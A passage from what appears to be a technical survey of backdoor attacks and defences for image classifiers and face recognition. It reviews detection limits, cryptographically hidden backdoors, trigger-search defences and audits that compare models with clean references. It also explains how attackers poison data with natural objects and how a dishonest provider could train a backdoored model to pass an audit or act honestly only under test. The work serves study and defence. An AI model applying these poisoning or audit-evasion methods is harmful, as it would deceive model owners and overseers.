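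Suitable photographs are also easy to find. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images for objects that often appear alongside many others. In Open Images, which lists every object in each picture, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards. In ImageNet, chain-link fences appear with tigers, cougars and baseball players. The researchers made such an object a trigger by mislabelling the pictures that contained it. They did not need to photograph or edit anything, so a defence that looks for signs of editing would find none.

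Ten-class models trained on Open Images at an injection rate of 20% gave the attacker's label to 68% of pictures with the trigger object and reached a clean accuracy of 72%. Models trained without the relabelled pictures gave that label to 0% of pictures with the trigger object and had a clean accuracy of 79%. The attack is much less reliable than one triggered by sunglasses on faces, and it lowers clean accuracy by about seven points.

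The 0% also shows that these objects, unlike the tennis ball, are not natural backdoors, despite the paper's title. Jeans pushed the model towards the attacker's label only after somebody changed the labels. Photographs showing the same object alongside many others do occur naturally. Wenger and colleagues excluded people and body parts as triggers because they get into too many pictures by accident. An attacker faces the same trade-off, since a more common object looks more innocent but sets off the backdoor by accident more often.

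The four defences did poorly on these models too. Neural Cleanse flagged the target label in 16% of the models. Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned examples, Spectral Signatures 65% and STRIP 4%. Removing the examples Spectral Signatures had flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4%. However, if the ten classes were equal in size, poisoned pictures would make up about 71% of the target label. As in the study of faces, the results of Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures therefore provide little evidence about latent separability.

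### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turned the general claim into a theorem. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀ and the attacker's examples from another, P_b. If the attacker replaces a share γ of the training data, the examples come from the mixture

$$P_1=\gamma P_b+(1-\gamma)P_0$$

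The backdoor detector classifies a training set of N examples as coming from either P₀ or P₁. Its risk is the average of its false positive rate and the rate at which it misses backdoors, so guessing at random gives a risk of one half.

Detection is hopeless if P_b is the same as P₀. Pichler and colleagues therefore require the two to be at least 1−β apart in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example. They prove that, if the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below one half against every such pair of distributions, even when β is small and the distributions barely overlap. This holds even if the defender knows P₀ exactly and sees the whole training set. A defender who has only the finished model and some clean pictures knows less, so cannot do better.

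For a finite number of possible examples, |𝒳|, a guaranteed risk of at most α requires

$$N\;\ge\;\sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)+\tfrac{1}{4}L^2}\;-\;\tfrac{1}{2}L,\qquad\text{where } L=-\log(2\alpha)$$

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, detection on images the size of CIFAR-10's would require a training set of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about ten. Pichler and colleagues also proved that, conversely, detection is possible when the number of possible examples is small enough relative to the size of the training set.

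A simplified case shows why the numbers are so huge. Suppose that every possible picture is equally likely in the clean data, and that the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. Any poisoned picture could also have appeared in the clean data, so the only sign of poisoning is that exact duplicates appear sooner than expected. Duplicates appear only when the training set is very roughly as large as the square root of the number of possible pictures.

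Real photographs are not like this, because nearly all arrangements of pixels are noise that no camera would record, so the figures don't estimate how much data a practical defence needs. The theorem also requires only that the attacker's examples differ from the clean ones, even if training on them gives the attacker no control over the model. Pichler and colleagues partly address this with a small working attack. Their detector projects labelled points onto a fixed line and checks whether the projections follow the expected distribution. The attacker knows the line, and moves and relabels about half of 150 points in a way that keeps this distribution the same. The detector misses the attack, although the classifier's decision boundary moves.

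But if the defender also knows P_b, the problem becomes a textbook test between two known distributions, and how well detection can work depends only on how different they are and how much poison there is. Pichler and colleagues conclude that backdoor detection requires a specific assumption about the data or the attacker's strategy.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, found conditions under which detection does work. They studied checks on inputs to a running model, using a game in which the attacker may alter the model in any way. The attacker first picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class F. The game then draws a trigger x* at random from D, and the attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class that satisfies

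$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The two functions almost always agree but differ on the trigger. Finally, the defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

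$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\cdot\varepsilon)\big)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can assign labels in every possible combination. For a class with a dimension of one million, reliable detection requires a backdoor that changes the answer on far fewer than one input in a million. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect here, because the defender can learn the original function from the model's ordinary behaviour and compare its prediction for the suspicious input with the model's answer.

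The result depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Consider functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger x* in advance, the original function could return 1 on x*, and the backdoored one on some other random input. Whether the function was original or backdoored, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on a single input, along with an input on which it returns 0, and could not tell which function came first. As Christiano and colleagues put it, the attacker would be removing an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one. The cats in hats raise the same difficulty, since a defender who doesn't know the original state cannot recognise a change from it.

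The game is only a loose model of attacks with physical triggers, because the attacker chooses the trigger and can look for an object that suits the data. A physical trigger also corresponds to many possible photographs rather than a single input. Limits on computing time make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the broad class of polynomial-size circuits, even when the trigger is random.

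### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as undetectable if no algorithm with a feasible (polynomial) running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The guarantee has two versions, one against defenders with black-box access and a stronger one against defenders with white-box access.

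Their black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The malicious trainer adds a signature check to an existing model. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and overrides the model's output if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the check.

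The white-box construction applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, whose first weights are random and stay fixed. It classifies an input x by

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

where the gᵢ and bᵢ are random and training sets only the wᵢ. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. They still look random, but adding a secret vector to any input now shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses all the signs and with them the answer. Detecting the tampering would mean solving lattice problems on which much of modern cryptography relies.

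Both constructions require far more access than adding photographs to a training set. In one the attacker supplies the model, and in the other the attacker controls the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that poisoned labels alone cannot hide a trigger in the same way. If ordinary training on the attacker's examples teaches a model the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender who has as many correctly sorted examples can run the same training and recover the rule. The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rather than detecting that one exists, and Kaneko's experiments are on language models. For a defender facing a physical trigger, the difficulty is getting the correctly sorted examples.

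Neither of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues is likely to work through a camera. In the signature version, the trigger depends on the rest of the picture, so the attacker would have to know the picture before the camera took it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate noise much smaller than the trigger itself, but the attacker would still have to know the picture in advance. The white-box version is more promising for the attacker because the same vector works on every input, but the vector has to arrive at the right strength. At twice the strength, the half turn that changes the answer becomes a full turn, which leaves the answer unchanged. An object in the scene also covers what is behind it, whereas the construction adds numbers to the picture and leaves the rest intact.

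The white-box proof does not cover the networks people normally use for vision either. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have, and the 2022 work did not test a real architecture. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks and reports that defences which examine the weights failed in experiments. It gives no formal proof, because nobody has characterised the distribution of trained weights.

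*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a deep network can be undetectable, up to a small error, even to a defender with unlimited computing power. The proof requires a random first layer that stays fixed during training. The attacker's power is also different, since the backdoor lets them make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. These results rule out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will reveal a backdoor when the trainer is dishonest. We can conclude much less from them about a backdoor planted by poisoning a photo collection and triggered by a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses.

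### Flagging every shortcut

A defender might reply that a model's owner should want to know about any shortcut, such as a tennis ball that changes the model's answer, whether or not somebody planned it. Khaddaj and colleagues partly accept this. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) similarly says that detecting other practices by which a model's provider harms customers is "not necessarily a flaw".

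A defence's false positive rate depends on what counts as a backdoor. If a backdoor is a behaviour that somebody planted, every natural shortcut that the defence flags in a clean model is a false positive. In an invented example, 10 models out of 1,000 have planted backdoors, and a defence flags all 10 but also flags natural shortcuts in 60% of the clean models. It flags 604 models in total, and fewer than 2% of them have planted backdoors. If a backdoor is instead any feature that lets an outsider force an output, the other 594 alarms are also correct, but an alarm no longer indicates whether the supplier is honest.

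No study appears to have measured how often such a defence would flag clean models. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences have been tested only on backdoored models.

The broader definition is still useful to an owner who is willing to repair a model without knowing whether anyone attacked it. But a defence based on it still needs an assumption, because a strong feature is not always a shortcut. Cat ears should lead a model to predict "cat". A few pictures of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature by the definition of Khaddaj and colleagues. A defence that removed those pictures would damage the model. To decide that ears are legitimate and hats are not, the defender has to know what the labels mean and which parts of a picture should determine them.

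Natural shortcuts also give an attacker less choice. The tennis ball pushes the model towards "tennis ball", which doesn't help an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to answer "Alice". *Detecting Semantic Backdoors* notes that an attacker has a reason to choose a trigger outside the clean distribution, since otherwise there would be no need for an attack. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) gives a related result for triggers that add the same change to every input. For a change of a given size, the most effective direction is the one in which clean data become rare fastest. Real objects don't add a constant change, so the result may not carry over to them. But it suggests that blending in with clean data can make an attack less effective, which a defender could use.

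### The assumptions available

A defender can make assumptions about five things. The table gives examples of each and of what would defeat them.

| Assumption about | Example | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | It is small, or it is one of a list of likely objects | A large trigger, or an object missing from the list |
| The model | A backdoored model differs measurably from trusted ones | A backdoored model made to resemble them |
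| The training data | Poisoned examples have wrong labels or form a separate group | Correct labels, or activations that overlap with clean ones |
| The incoming input | The model's answer to a triggered picture is unusually stable | An object whose effect disappears when the picture changes |
| The attacker's budget | The attacker can poison only a limited number of examples | A larger supply of poisoned examples |

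One defence can make several of these assumptions. Spectral Signatures assumes both that the activations of poisoned and clean examples separate and that poison makes up less than half of the examples with a given label. An assumption about the attacker's budget can also lead to a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack within that budget will succeed, but this requires another assumption about the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that such a defence has to rely on features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features, like those of a rare dog breed, appear in only a few examples, so if the model is to stay accurate, the guarantees can cover only small numbers of poisoned examples.

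## Searching a list of plausible trigger objects

An attacker who wants to fool a face-recognition camera has to wear the trigger in front of other people, and a hat or a pair of glasses would attract less attention than a patch of coloured noise on the forehead. If the defender can list the objects an attacker might plausibly wear, they can search for a backdoor by pasting a picture of each object onto clean images of faces and checking whether the model starts identifying everyone as the same person.

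Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, built a defence on this assumption. They argue that few objects could serve as a trigger without arousing suspicion, particularly in face recognition. The defender needs white-box access to the finished model and some clean pictures, but no poisoned ones. (Raj posted the paper online in June 2025, but ICIP, a conference on image processing, had accepted it in 2021. It is therefore about as old as the study of physical triggers on ten volunteers.)

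### From a pixel pattern to an object

Trying every object at every position and size takes a lot of computing, so Raj and colleagues first use trigger inversion to get a rough idea of where the trigger sits and what colours it has. For a suspected target label t, they search for a pattern v that makes the model f answer t when they add it to a clean face x:

$$\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(\mathbf 1_t,\,f(x+v)\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\,\lVert v\rVert_1\Big]$$

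𝔼ₓ means an average over the clean faces. The first term is cross-entropy, a common training loss that is low when the model gives t a high probability. The second is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours patches of even colour over speckle. The third is an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the pixel changes and stops the pattern from spreading across the whole picture. The weights start at λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.05, and the search raises λ₂ if a pattern that works on most faces still covers at least half the picture. Neural Cleanse judges a model by the size of such a pattern, whereas Raj and colleagues use the pattern only as a clue.

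They then slide each object on the list across the pattern. At each position, they subtract each pixel of the object from the pattern pixel beneath it, square the differences and add them up. The position with the smallest total is the best match. Suppose one row of the pattern is 0, 0, 80, 90, 0 and the object is two pixels with the values 85 and 85 (invented numbers). At the left end of the row the total is 85² + 85² = 14,450, but over the 80 and the 90 it is 5² + 5² = 50, so the object goes there.

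This comparison could go wrong for dark objects. In the pattern, 0 means no change in brightness, but in the picture of the object, 0 means black. A black object with the values 0 and 0 would therefore match the empty left end of the row perfectly, even though the trigger is elsewhere. Raj and colleagues do not break their results down by colour, so it is unclear how much this matters.

They repeat the matching with the object at several sizes. At each size s, they paste the object Δ at its best location l_s onto n clean faces and count how often the model answers t. The object's score is the highest success rate at any size:

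$$p_{\Delta}=\max_{s}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(\mathrm{paste}(x_i,\Delta,l_s,s))=t\big]$$

Sorting the objects by this score puts the likeliest trigger at the top.

The attacker can also plant a backdoor that responds only to a combination of objects, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie. With fifty candidate objects, a brute-force search has to try 1,225 pairs. Raj and colleagues avoid this by using k-means to cluster the pattern's non-zero pixels by position and colour, which gives one region for each object. For each region, they try every object while leaving the raw pattern in the other regions, and keep the object that works best. Finding two objects then takes 100 trials instead of 1,225, before counting positions and sizes. However, the defender has to specify how many objects to look for.

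### How often it found the right object

Raj and colleagues trained their networks to recognise 1,283 people using about 600,000 video stills from the YouTube Aligned Faces dataset. They planted a single-object backdoor in each of 50 networks, using a different accessory each time. The accessories were sunglasses, hats, bow ties, false moustaches and masks in various colours and shapes. Each attack used 500 poisoned pictures, less than 0.1% of the training set, and on average the model gave the attacker's label to 99% of faces with the trigger.

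Another ten networks responded only when two accessories appeared together. These attacks required much more control over training, because every batch of 32 pictures contained ten with both objects and ten with only one. Someone who only contributes pictures to a dataset cannot control the makeup of each batch.

The defender's list also had 50 accessories of the same five kinds, but not the same items. For instance, the red sunglasses on the list were a different model from the attacker's. An identification counted as correct if an object of the right kind and colour was among the five highest scorers. The table compares the full method with a version without the total-variation penalty and with a brute-force search that needs no inversion. The last two columns describe the best candidate each search found in each network.

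| Test | Search | Right kind and colour in top five | Networks where best candidate worked on over 80% of faces | Average success rate of best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object, list of 50 | Full method | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| | L1 penalty only | 66% | 86% | 94% |
| | Brute force | 56% | 82% | 91% |
| One object, list of 151 | Full method | 68% | 96% | 96% |
| | L1 penalty only | 60% | 96% | 97% |
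| | Brute force | 38% | 84% | 90% |
| Two objects, list of 50 | Full method | 20% | 80% | 89% |
| | L1 penalty only | 10% | 50% | 79% |
| | Brute force | 0% | 10% | 49% |

With single objects, the full method identified 37 of the 50 triggers (74%) and brute force identified 28 (56%). If only one object on the list matched the trigger's kind and colour, five random picks from the list would include it 10% of the time. The list therefore accounts for much of the success, and the inversion adds 18 percentage points.

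The comparison may also slightly understate how well brute force can do. The brute-force search presumably used a coarse grid, because a search that tried every position and size would find a placement at least as effective as the guided one. A finer grid would narrow the gap but take more computing.

For the list of 151, Raj and colleagues added 101 objects from Caltech-101, a general collection of object pictures. The full method then identified fewer triggers correctly, but its best candidate worked on over 80% of faces in more of the networks. Some of the new objects evidently set off backdoors better than accessories of the same kind as the real trigger did. This doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to know whether the model is safe, but someone who wants to tell guards what to look out for may get the wrong object.

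The 20% figure for combinations means two networks out of ten. The objects that the search returned still worked on 89% of faces on average. In one network, they differed only slightly in colour from the attacker's objects and worked on 99.7% of faces. With only ten networks, these percentages are rough.

### Pasted triggers and a matching list

Raj and colleagues created the poisoned pictures by blending images of the accessories into the faces at 20–40% strength, rather than photographing people wearing them. The defence also pasted its candidates digitally. This made the inversion easier, because each network had learned a single image of an object on faces that were already aligned. Photographs of real objects might defeat the defence, as they probably defeated Neural Cleanse.

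A list search can still work when inversion fails, because brute force doesn't need a recovered pattern to start from. The study of ten volunteers gives some reason to expect pasted candidates to expose a backdoor planted with photographs, since models trained on pasted sunglasses and bandanas responded to the real ones. But a defender would need models trained on photographs of real objects to respond to pasted ones, which Raj and colleagues did not test. The experiment would be fairly easy to run.

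A more serious limitation is that the attacker's trigger always belonged to one of the five kinds of accessory on the defender's list, even when the list grew to 151. The results therefore show how well the defence picks out a trigger when the list includes something very like it. Removing every hat from the list and then attacking with hats would have shown what happens when the defender fails to anticipate the kind of object used.

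### How much an alarm means

A defender who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor also doesn't know the target label. Raj and colleagues therefore repeat the search for every label and flag the model if any object's success rate exceeds a threshold δ for any label. They tested this on ten clean and ten backdoored networks and report an AUROC of 0.817. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With δ at 80%, the true positive rate was 0.94 and the false positive rate was 0.5.

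The rate of 0.94 is an average over ten runs, each using ten backdoored networks that Raj and colleagues drew at random from the 50. It therefore corresponds to 94 alarms in 100 checks, many of them on networks drawn more than once.

The paper describes no such pool of clean networks, only ten variants of one architecture. If the same ten were used every time, the false positive rate is five networks out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%. A high rate is not surprising, because any one of the 64,150 combinations of 1,283 labels and 50 objects can set off the alarm.

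Suppose that 1% of the models a company might download have a backdoor. The probability that a flagged model is one of them is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.94\times0.01}{0.94\times0.01+0.5\times0.99}\approx0.019$$

Among 10,000 models, the defence would flag 94 of the 100 with backdoors and 4,950 of the 9,900 without. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to only about 1.9%, which is little reason to reject a model. At the ends of the confidence interval, the 1.9% becomes roughly 5% and 1%. A pass is more informative to the company, because only 6 of the 4,956 models that pass would have a backdoor, or 0.12%, about an eighth of the original risk.

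For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be just under 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing more than 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Raj and colleagues count these alarms as false positives but interpret the high rate as a sign that the method finds unintended backdoors. This is convincing for the networks they had poisoned, because objects the attacker had not chosen often worked as triggers too. The clean networks contained no planted behaviour that could have spread to similar objects, but some of their alarms may still come from natural backdoors, since an alarm means that a pasted object made the model give one person's name to more than 80% of the faces.

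But the search puts an object wherever it best fits the pattern, which may be somewhere nobody could wear it. An enlarged mask might also hide so much of each face that the model can no longer tell people apart and gives them all the same label. Raj and colleagues did not try the objects on real people, so it is unknown whether either explanation accounts for the alarms.

The owner of a flagged model could test the result physically. If the search flags a red hat, for example, the owner can put one on several colleagues and stand them in front of the camera. If the system identifies all of them as the same person, the shortcut is real, whatever its origin. A blurred mask from Neural Cleanse is hard to check this way. The physical test makes a false positive rate of 50% more tolerable, provided the owner is prepared to run it on half of all clean models.

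### Objects missing from the list

An attacker who knows the list can look for a trigger object that isn't on it. This is easier on a street or in a kitchen, which are full of objects, than at an office entrance, which allows few accessories. In their work on natural backdoor datasets, Wenger and colleagues expect a realistic attacker to choose from a broad set of natural objects. A defender could draw up a list by searching photo collections, as they did, but it would contain only objects named in the collections' labels.

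The list does not need to include the exact trigger object, because similar objects often activate a backdoor too, as they did with the bandana backdoor. A list that covers the right kind of object therefore makes the attack harder, because the attacker can make the backdoor more selective only by getting more pictures into the training set.

*FlowHijack* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots, in which the trigger can be the state of an ordinary object, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer. It calls these object state triggers. A defender with "cup" and "drawer" on the list could still miss the trigger by pasting in an upright cup and a closed drawer. The search would miss an interaction between two people or a change in the lighting for the same reason. The defender could add such conditions to the list and edit the pictures to match, but the number of combinations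 grows quickly. Fifty objects, each in four states and under five kinds of light, make 1,000 combinations.

### Generated candidates and descriptions in words

The defender can replace a hand-made list with a large collection of pictures. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SNAFUE. An image generator first produces patches that push the suspect model towards the target label. SNAFUE then searches a set of natural pictures for those that cause activations most similar to the patches' activations, and tests each match by pasting it into other pictures. Because SNAFUE compares activations instead of pixel values, it should not have the difficulty with black objects.

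Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a network trained on ImageNet. Four of the triggers were objects that happened to appear in ordinary photographs: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut. These are closer to real physical triggers than pasted accessories are, but the backdoors were weak, with success rates of 31–43%. The researchers showed the output of nine search methods to 100 people per method and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. SNAFUE was among the best methods, but no method led people to the right answer more than half the time. None of the methods worked for triggers that changed the picture's style.

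A defender would have a harder task than these participants, who knew there was a trigger and had the correct answer among their options. The searches were also given the target label. The test included no clean models, so it did not measure the false positive rate.

A 2024 competition invited new methods for this task, and its report, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), says that helping people identify triggers remains challenging. One of the four successful entries, FEUD by Moore and Shriver, generates a patch while steering the search away from the target label's normal appearance, because a picture of a goose wouldn't help identify the trigger for the label "goose". An image-captioning program then describes the patch in words, and FEUD refines the result. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a fine-tuned image generator set the record, ahead of FEUD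 and TextCAVs, another entry that used text. Text is still attractive for this problem because it can specify an object's state, as in "an open drawer", as easily as the object itself.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, do without a list and let a diffusion model invent the candidates. Such a model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. DISTIL uses the suspect classifier to steer each step. The diffusion model would normally draw the next, slightly cleaner picture from a distribution with mean μ_θ(x_t, t), and DISTIL shifts this mean to

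$$\tilde\mu=\mu_\theta(x_t,t)+\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x_t)}{f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x_t)}+\lambda_1\eta_t$$

Here x_t is the current picture and Σ_θ the covariance of the diffusion step. The gradient points in the direction that makes the target label more likely and a chosen source label less likely. The last term adds random noise η_t, to prevent the search from settling on a fragile pattern that would fool any network. DISTIL adds the finished pattern δ to other pictures x′ from the source class and measures how far the model's probabilities shift:

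$$\text{Score}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(y_{\text{tar}}\mid x'+\delta)-f(y_{\text{src}}\mid x'+\delta)\big]$$

The model's overall score is the highest one for any pair of labels, and a high score suggests a backdoor.

DISTIL classified 88.5% of models correctly on BackdoorBench and 81.4% on TrojAI, two collections of backdoored and clean classifiers. On backdoored object detectors, its accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 54.3% for the next best method. It clearly helps to restrict the search to pictures that the generator can make. When Mirzaei and colleagues searched the pixels directly, average accuracy on the TrojAI classifiers fell to about 66%, even though that version also used clean pictures. K-Arm, an older inversion method, still did better than DISTIL in three of the six TrojAI rounds, where most triggers were patches.

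Checking every pair of labels is slow, since a model that recognises 1,283 people has about 1.6 million pairs. Mirzaei and colleagues' shortcut tests each target label against only the least similar source label. In their own comparison, this lowers the TrojAI average by four points, although they say it does not sacrifice accuracy.

DISTIL assumes that its generator can produce something like the trigger, and that the trigger works when added to the pixels of the whole picture, although it is presented as making no strong assumptions about what the trigger looks like. A real object instead covers what is behind it. The main results also cover only digital triggers, don't include an attacker who knows the defence, and don't separate false alarms from missed backdoors. If the rates of these two errors were equal on BackdoorBench, about 7% of alarms would be correct when 1% of models have backdoors.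 That is better than the other defence's 1.9%, but the two were tested on different models and triggers.

With a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, the defender can write the list as a prompt. Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, asked five such models to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, accessories that seemed digitally inserted and other oddities. The defence flagged a picture if at least three of the five reported something suspicious. This method checks individual pictures, not a finished model, so the defender must already have a picture of the trigger.

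Wahida and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they tested only 100 pictures from each of three datasets. Of these, 10–17% were poisoned, with patches and make-up that had been added digitally. They also prompted the model to look for signs of editing, which a photograph of a person in real sunglasses doesn't have. If the prompt listed sunglasses themselves as suspicious, the defence would flag every employee who wears them.

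## Comparing a suspect model with trusted models or data

Some defences compare the suspect model with models, data or statistics that the defender trusts. They don't need to describe the trigger, so they avoid the problem of a trigger that is missing from a list of plausible objects or that an image generator can't draw. They do assume that planting a backdoor also changes how the model behaves on other inputs.

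### Posing as a customer

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* applies this idea to companies that train models for customers. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and sends the provider a dataset with exact training instructions. The authority can then use the same data and instructions to train clean versions itself and check whether the provider's model resembles them.

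The triggers in this study are whole categories of pictures unrelated to the model's task. The provider adds such pictures to the training set under one of the existing labels. In one example, a CIFAR-10 model learned to label pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The paper calls this a semantic backdoor and counts a trigger object in the scene as a special case, but its experiments use only whole categories.

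Parallel computing and rounding make even two honest training runs produce different weights, so the authority can't detect a backdoor just by repeating the training and comparing the weights. A dishonest provider can pass off the changes a backdoor causes as this normal variation. The authority therefore has to learn how much honest models differ. It trains 14 clean models that vary only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and 14 poisoned models with backdoors it chooses. The provider's backdoor can be different from the ones the authority chooses.

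To compare two models on a picture x, the authority uses their logits, the raw scores for each label before the model turns them into probabilities. If the two sets of logits are z₁ and z₂, the distance is

$$d(x)=1-\frac{\langle z_1,z_2\rangle}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

This is 0 when both models score the labels in the same proportions. The authority calculates it for many pictures and takes the standard deviation, which worked more reliably than the average, perhaps because a backdoor makes two models disagree sharply on a few pictures and hardly at all on the rest. The suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The poisoned models serve only to set the threshold, which the authority places where it maximises Youden's J:

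$$J=\text{true positive rate}+\text{true negative rate}-1$$

J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The choice of pictures matters too. Ordinary test pictures are the simplest option, but the authority can also use the suspect model to generate some. For the label "horse", it takes a real horse picture with internal features h and searches for features ĥ that still make the model answer "horse" but resemble h as little as possible:

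$$\min_{\hat h}\;\Big[\gamma\cos(h,\hat h)-p_{\text{horse}}(\hat h)\Big]$$

Here p is the model's probability for the label, and γ, set at 0.1, weights the two aims. A generator network then produces a picture with those features. For the model with the fruit backdoor, the generated "horses" looked like fruit. The method is similar to trigger inversion, but the authority doesn't have to recognise what the pictures show, only measure whether clean models react to them differently.

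The table gives J for each kind of picture and for K-Arm, the inversion method that did well on several rounds of TrojAI. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet categories. In adversarial training, the model learns from pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. The authority can ask the provider to train the model this way.

| Task and training | Test pictures | Generated pictures | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
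| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 100 faces, ordinary | 0.50 | 0.07 | – |

With adversarial training and test pictures, the method classified all 28 models correctly on both tasks. The researchers chose the distance measure after comparing many options on largely the same models, but it also did well on three other network types, with J between 0.86 and 1.00. The small number of models is a bigger limitation, because zero false alarms among 14 clean models is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 19%. At that rate, if one provider in a hundred cheated, only about 5% of alarms would be correct.

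The method did worst on faces, the case closest to the sunglasses attack. The models recognised 100 people, and the backdoor made them identify a stranger as one of the 100. J was only 0.71 even with the best of the five kinds of picture tried. The face models had ordinary training, so adversarial training might improve the result.

A sunglasses backdoor could be even harder to detect. Many of the poisoned models tended to give the target label to unrelated pictures from outside the task, as well as to the planted category. A backdoor that covers all fruit may spill over like this and so change the model widely, while one for a single kind of accessory, planted in photographs of faces, may have less effect on how the model handles other images.

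### A provider that knows the test

The paper also tests a provider that knows exactly how the authority will check the model. This provider first trains a clean model, then starts from its weights and trains a poisoned copy to give similar logits:

$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{CE}+(1-\alpha)\,d(x)$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and the second is the same distance the authority uses, measured between the poisoned copy and the clean model. The second term applies only to clean pictures, because the copy has to behave differently on poisoned ones. A small α keeps the copy close to the clean model but weakens the backdoor.

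Generated pictures worked better than test pictures against this attack, the reverse of the earlier result. In a trial with 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of them adaptive, generated pictures gave a J of 0.72, equivalent to 43 correct answers out of 50, while test pictures gave 0.48. Both figures used a reference pool of 180 models. With a pool of 28, generated pictures still gave 0.68.

The researchers describe this as a best-effort attack and don't rule out better ones. An obvious improvement would be to generate pictures from the poisoned copy during training and train it to match the clean model on those too, although this might erase the backdoor.

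A provider can also escape detection by behaving honestly whenever an order looks like a test, or by planting backdoors only for selected customers. A pass gives the public some evidence about the provider, but doesn't show that a model somebody else bought is free of backdoors. The check takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse its reference pool as long as the test task stays secret. The check doesn't work for models trained on a provider's private data, because the authority can't train the honest versions.

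### Counting an object detector's raw predictions

In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce DistScan, which replaces the reference models with a single list of numbers, each class's share of the training data. An object detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, then removes the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). DistScan looks at the predictions before this step. In a clean model, each class's share of these predictions should roughly match its share of the training data. Wang and colleagues found that planting a backdoor shifts the prediction shares, even on pictures without the trigger.

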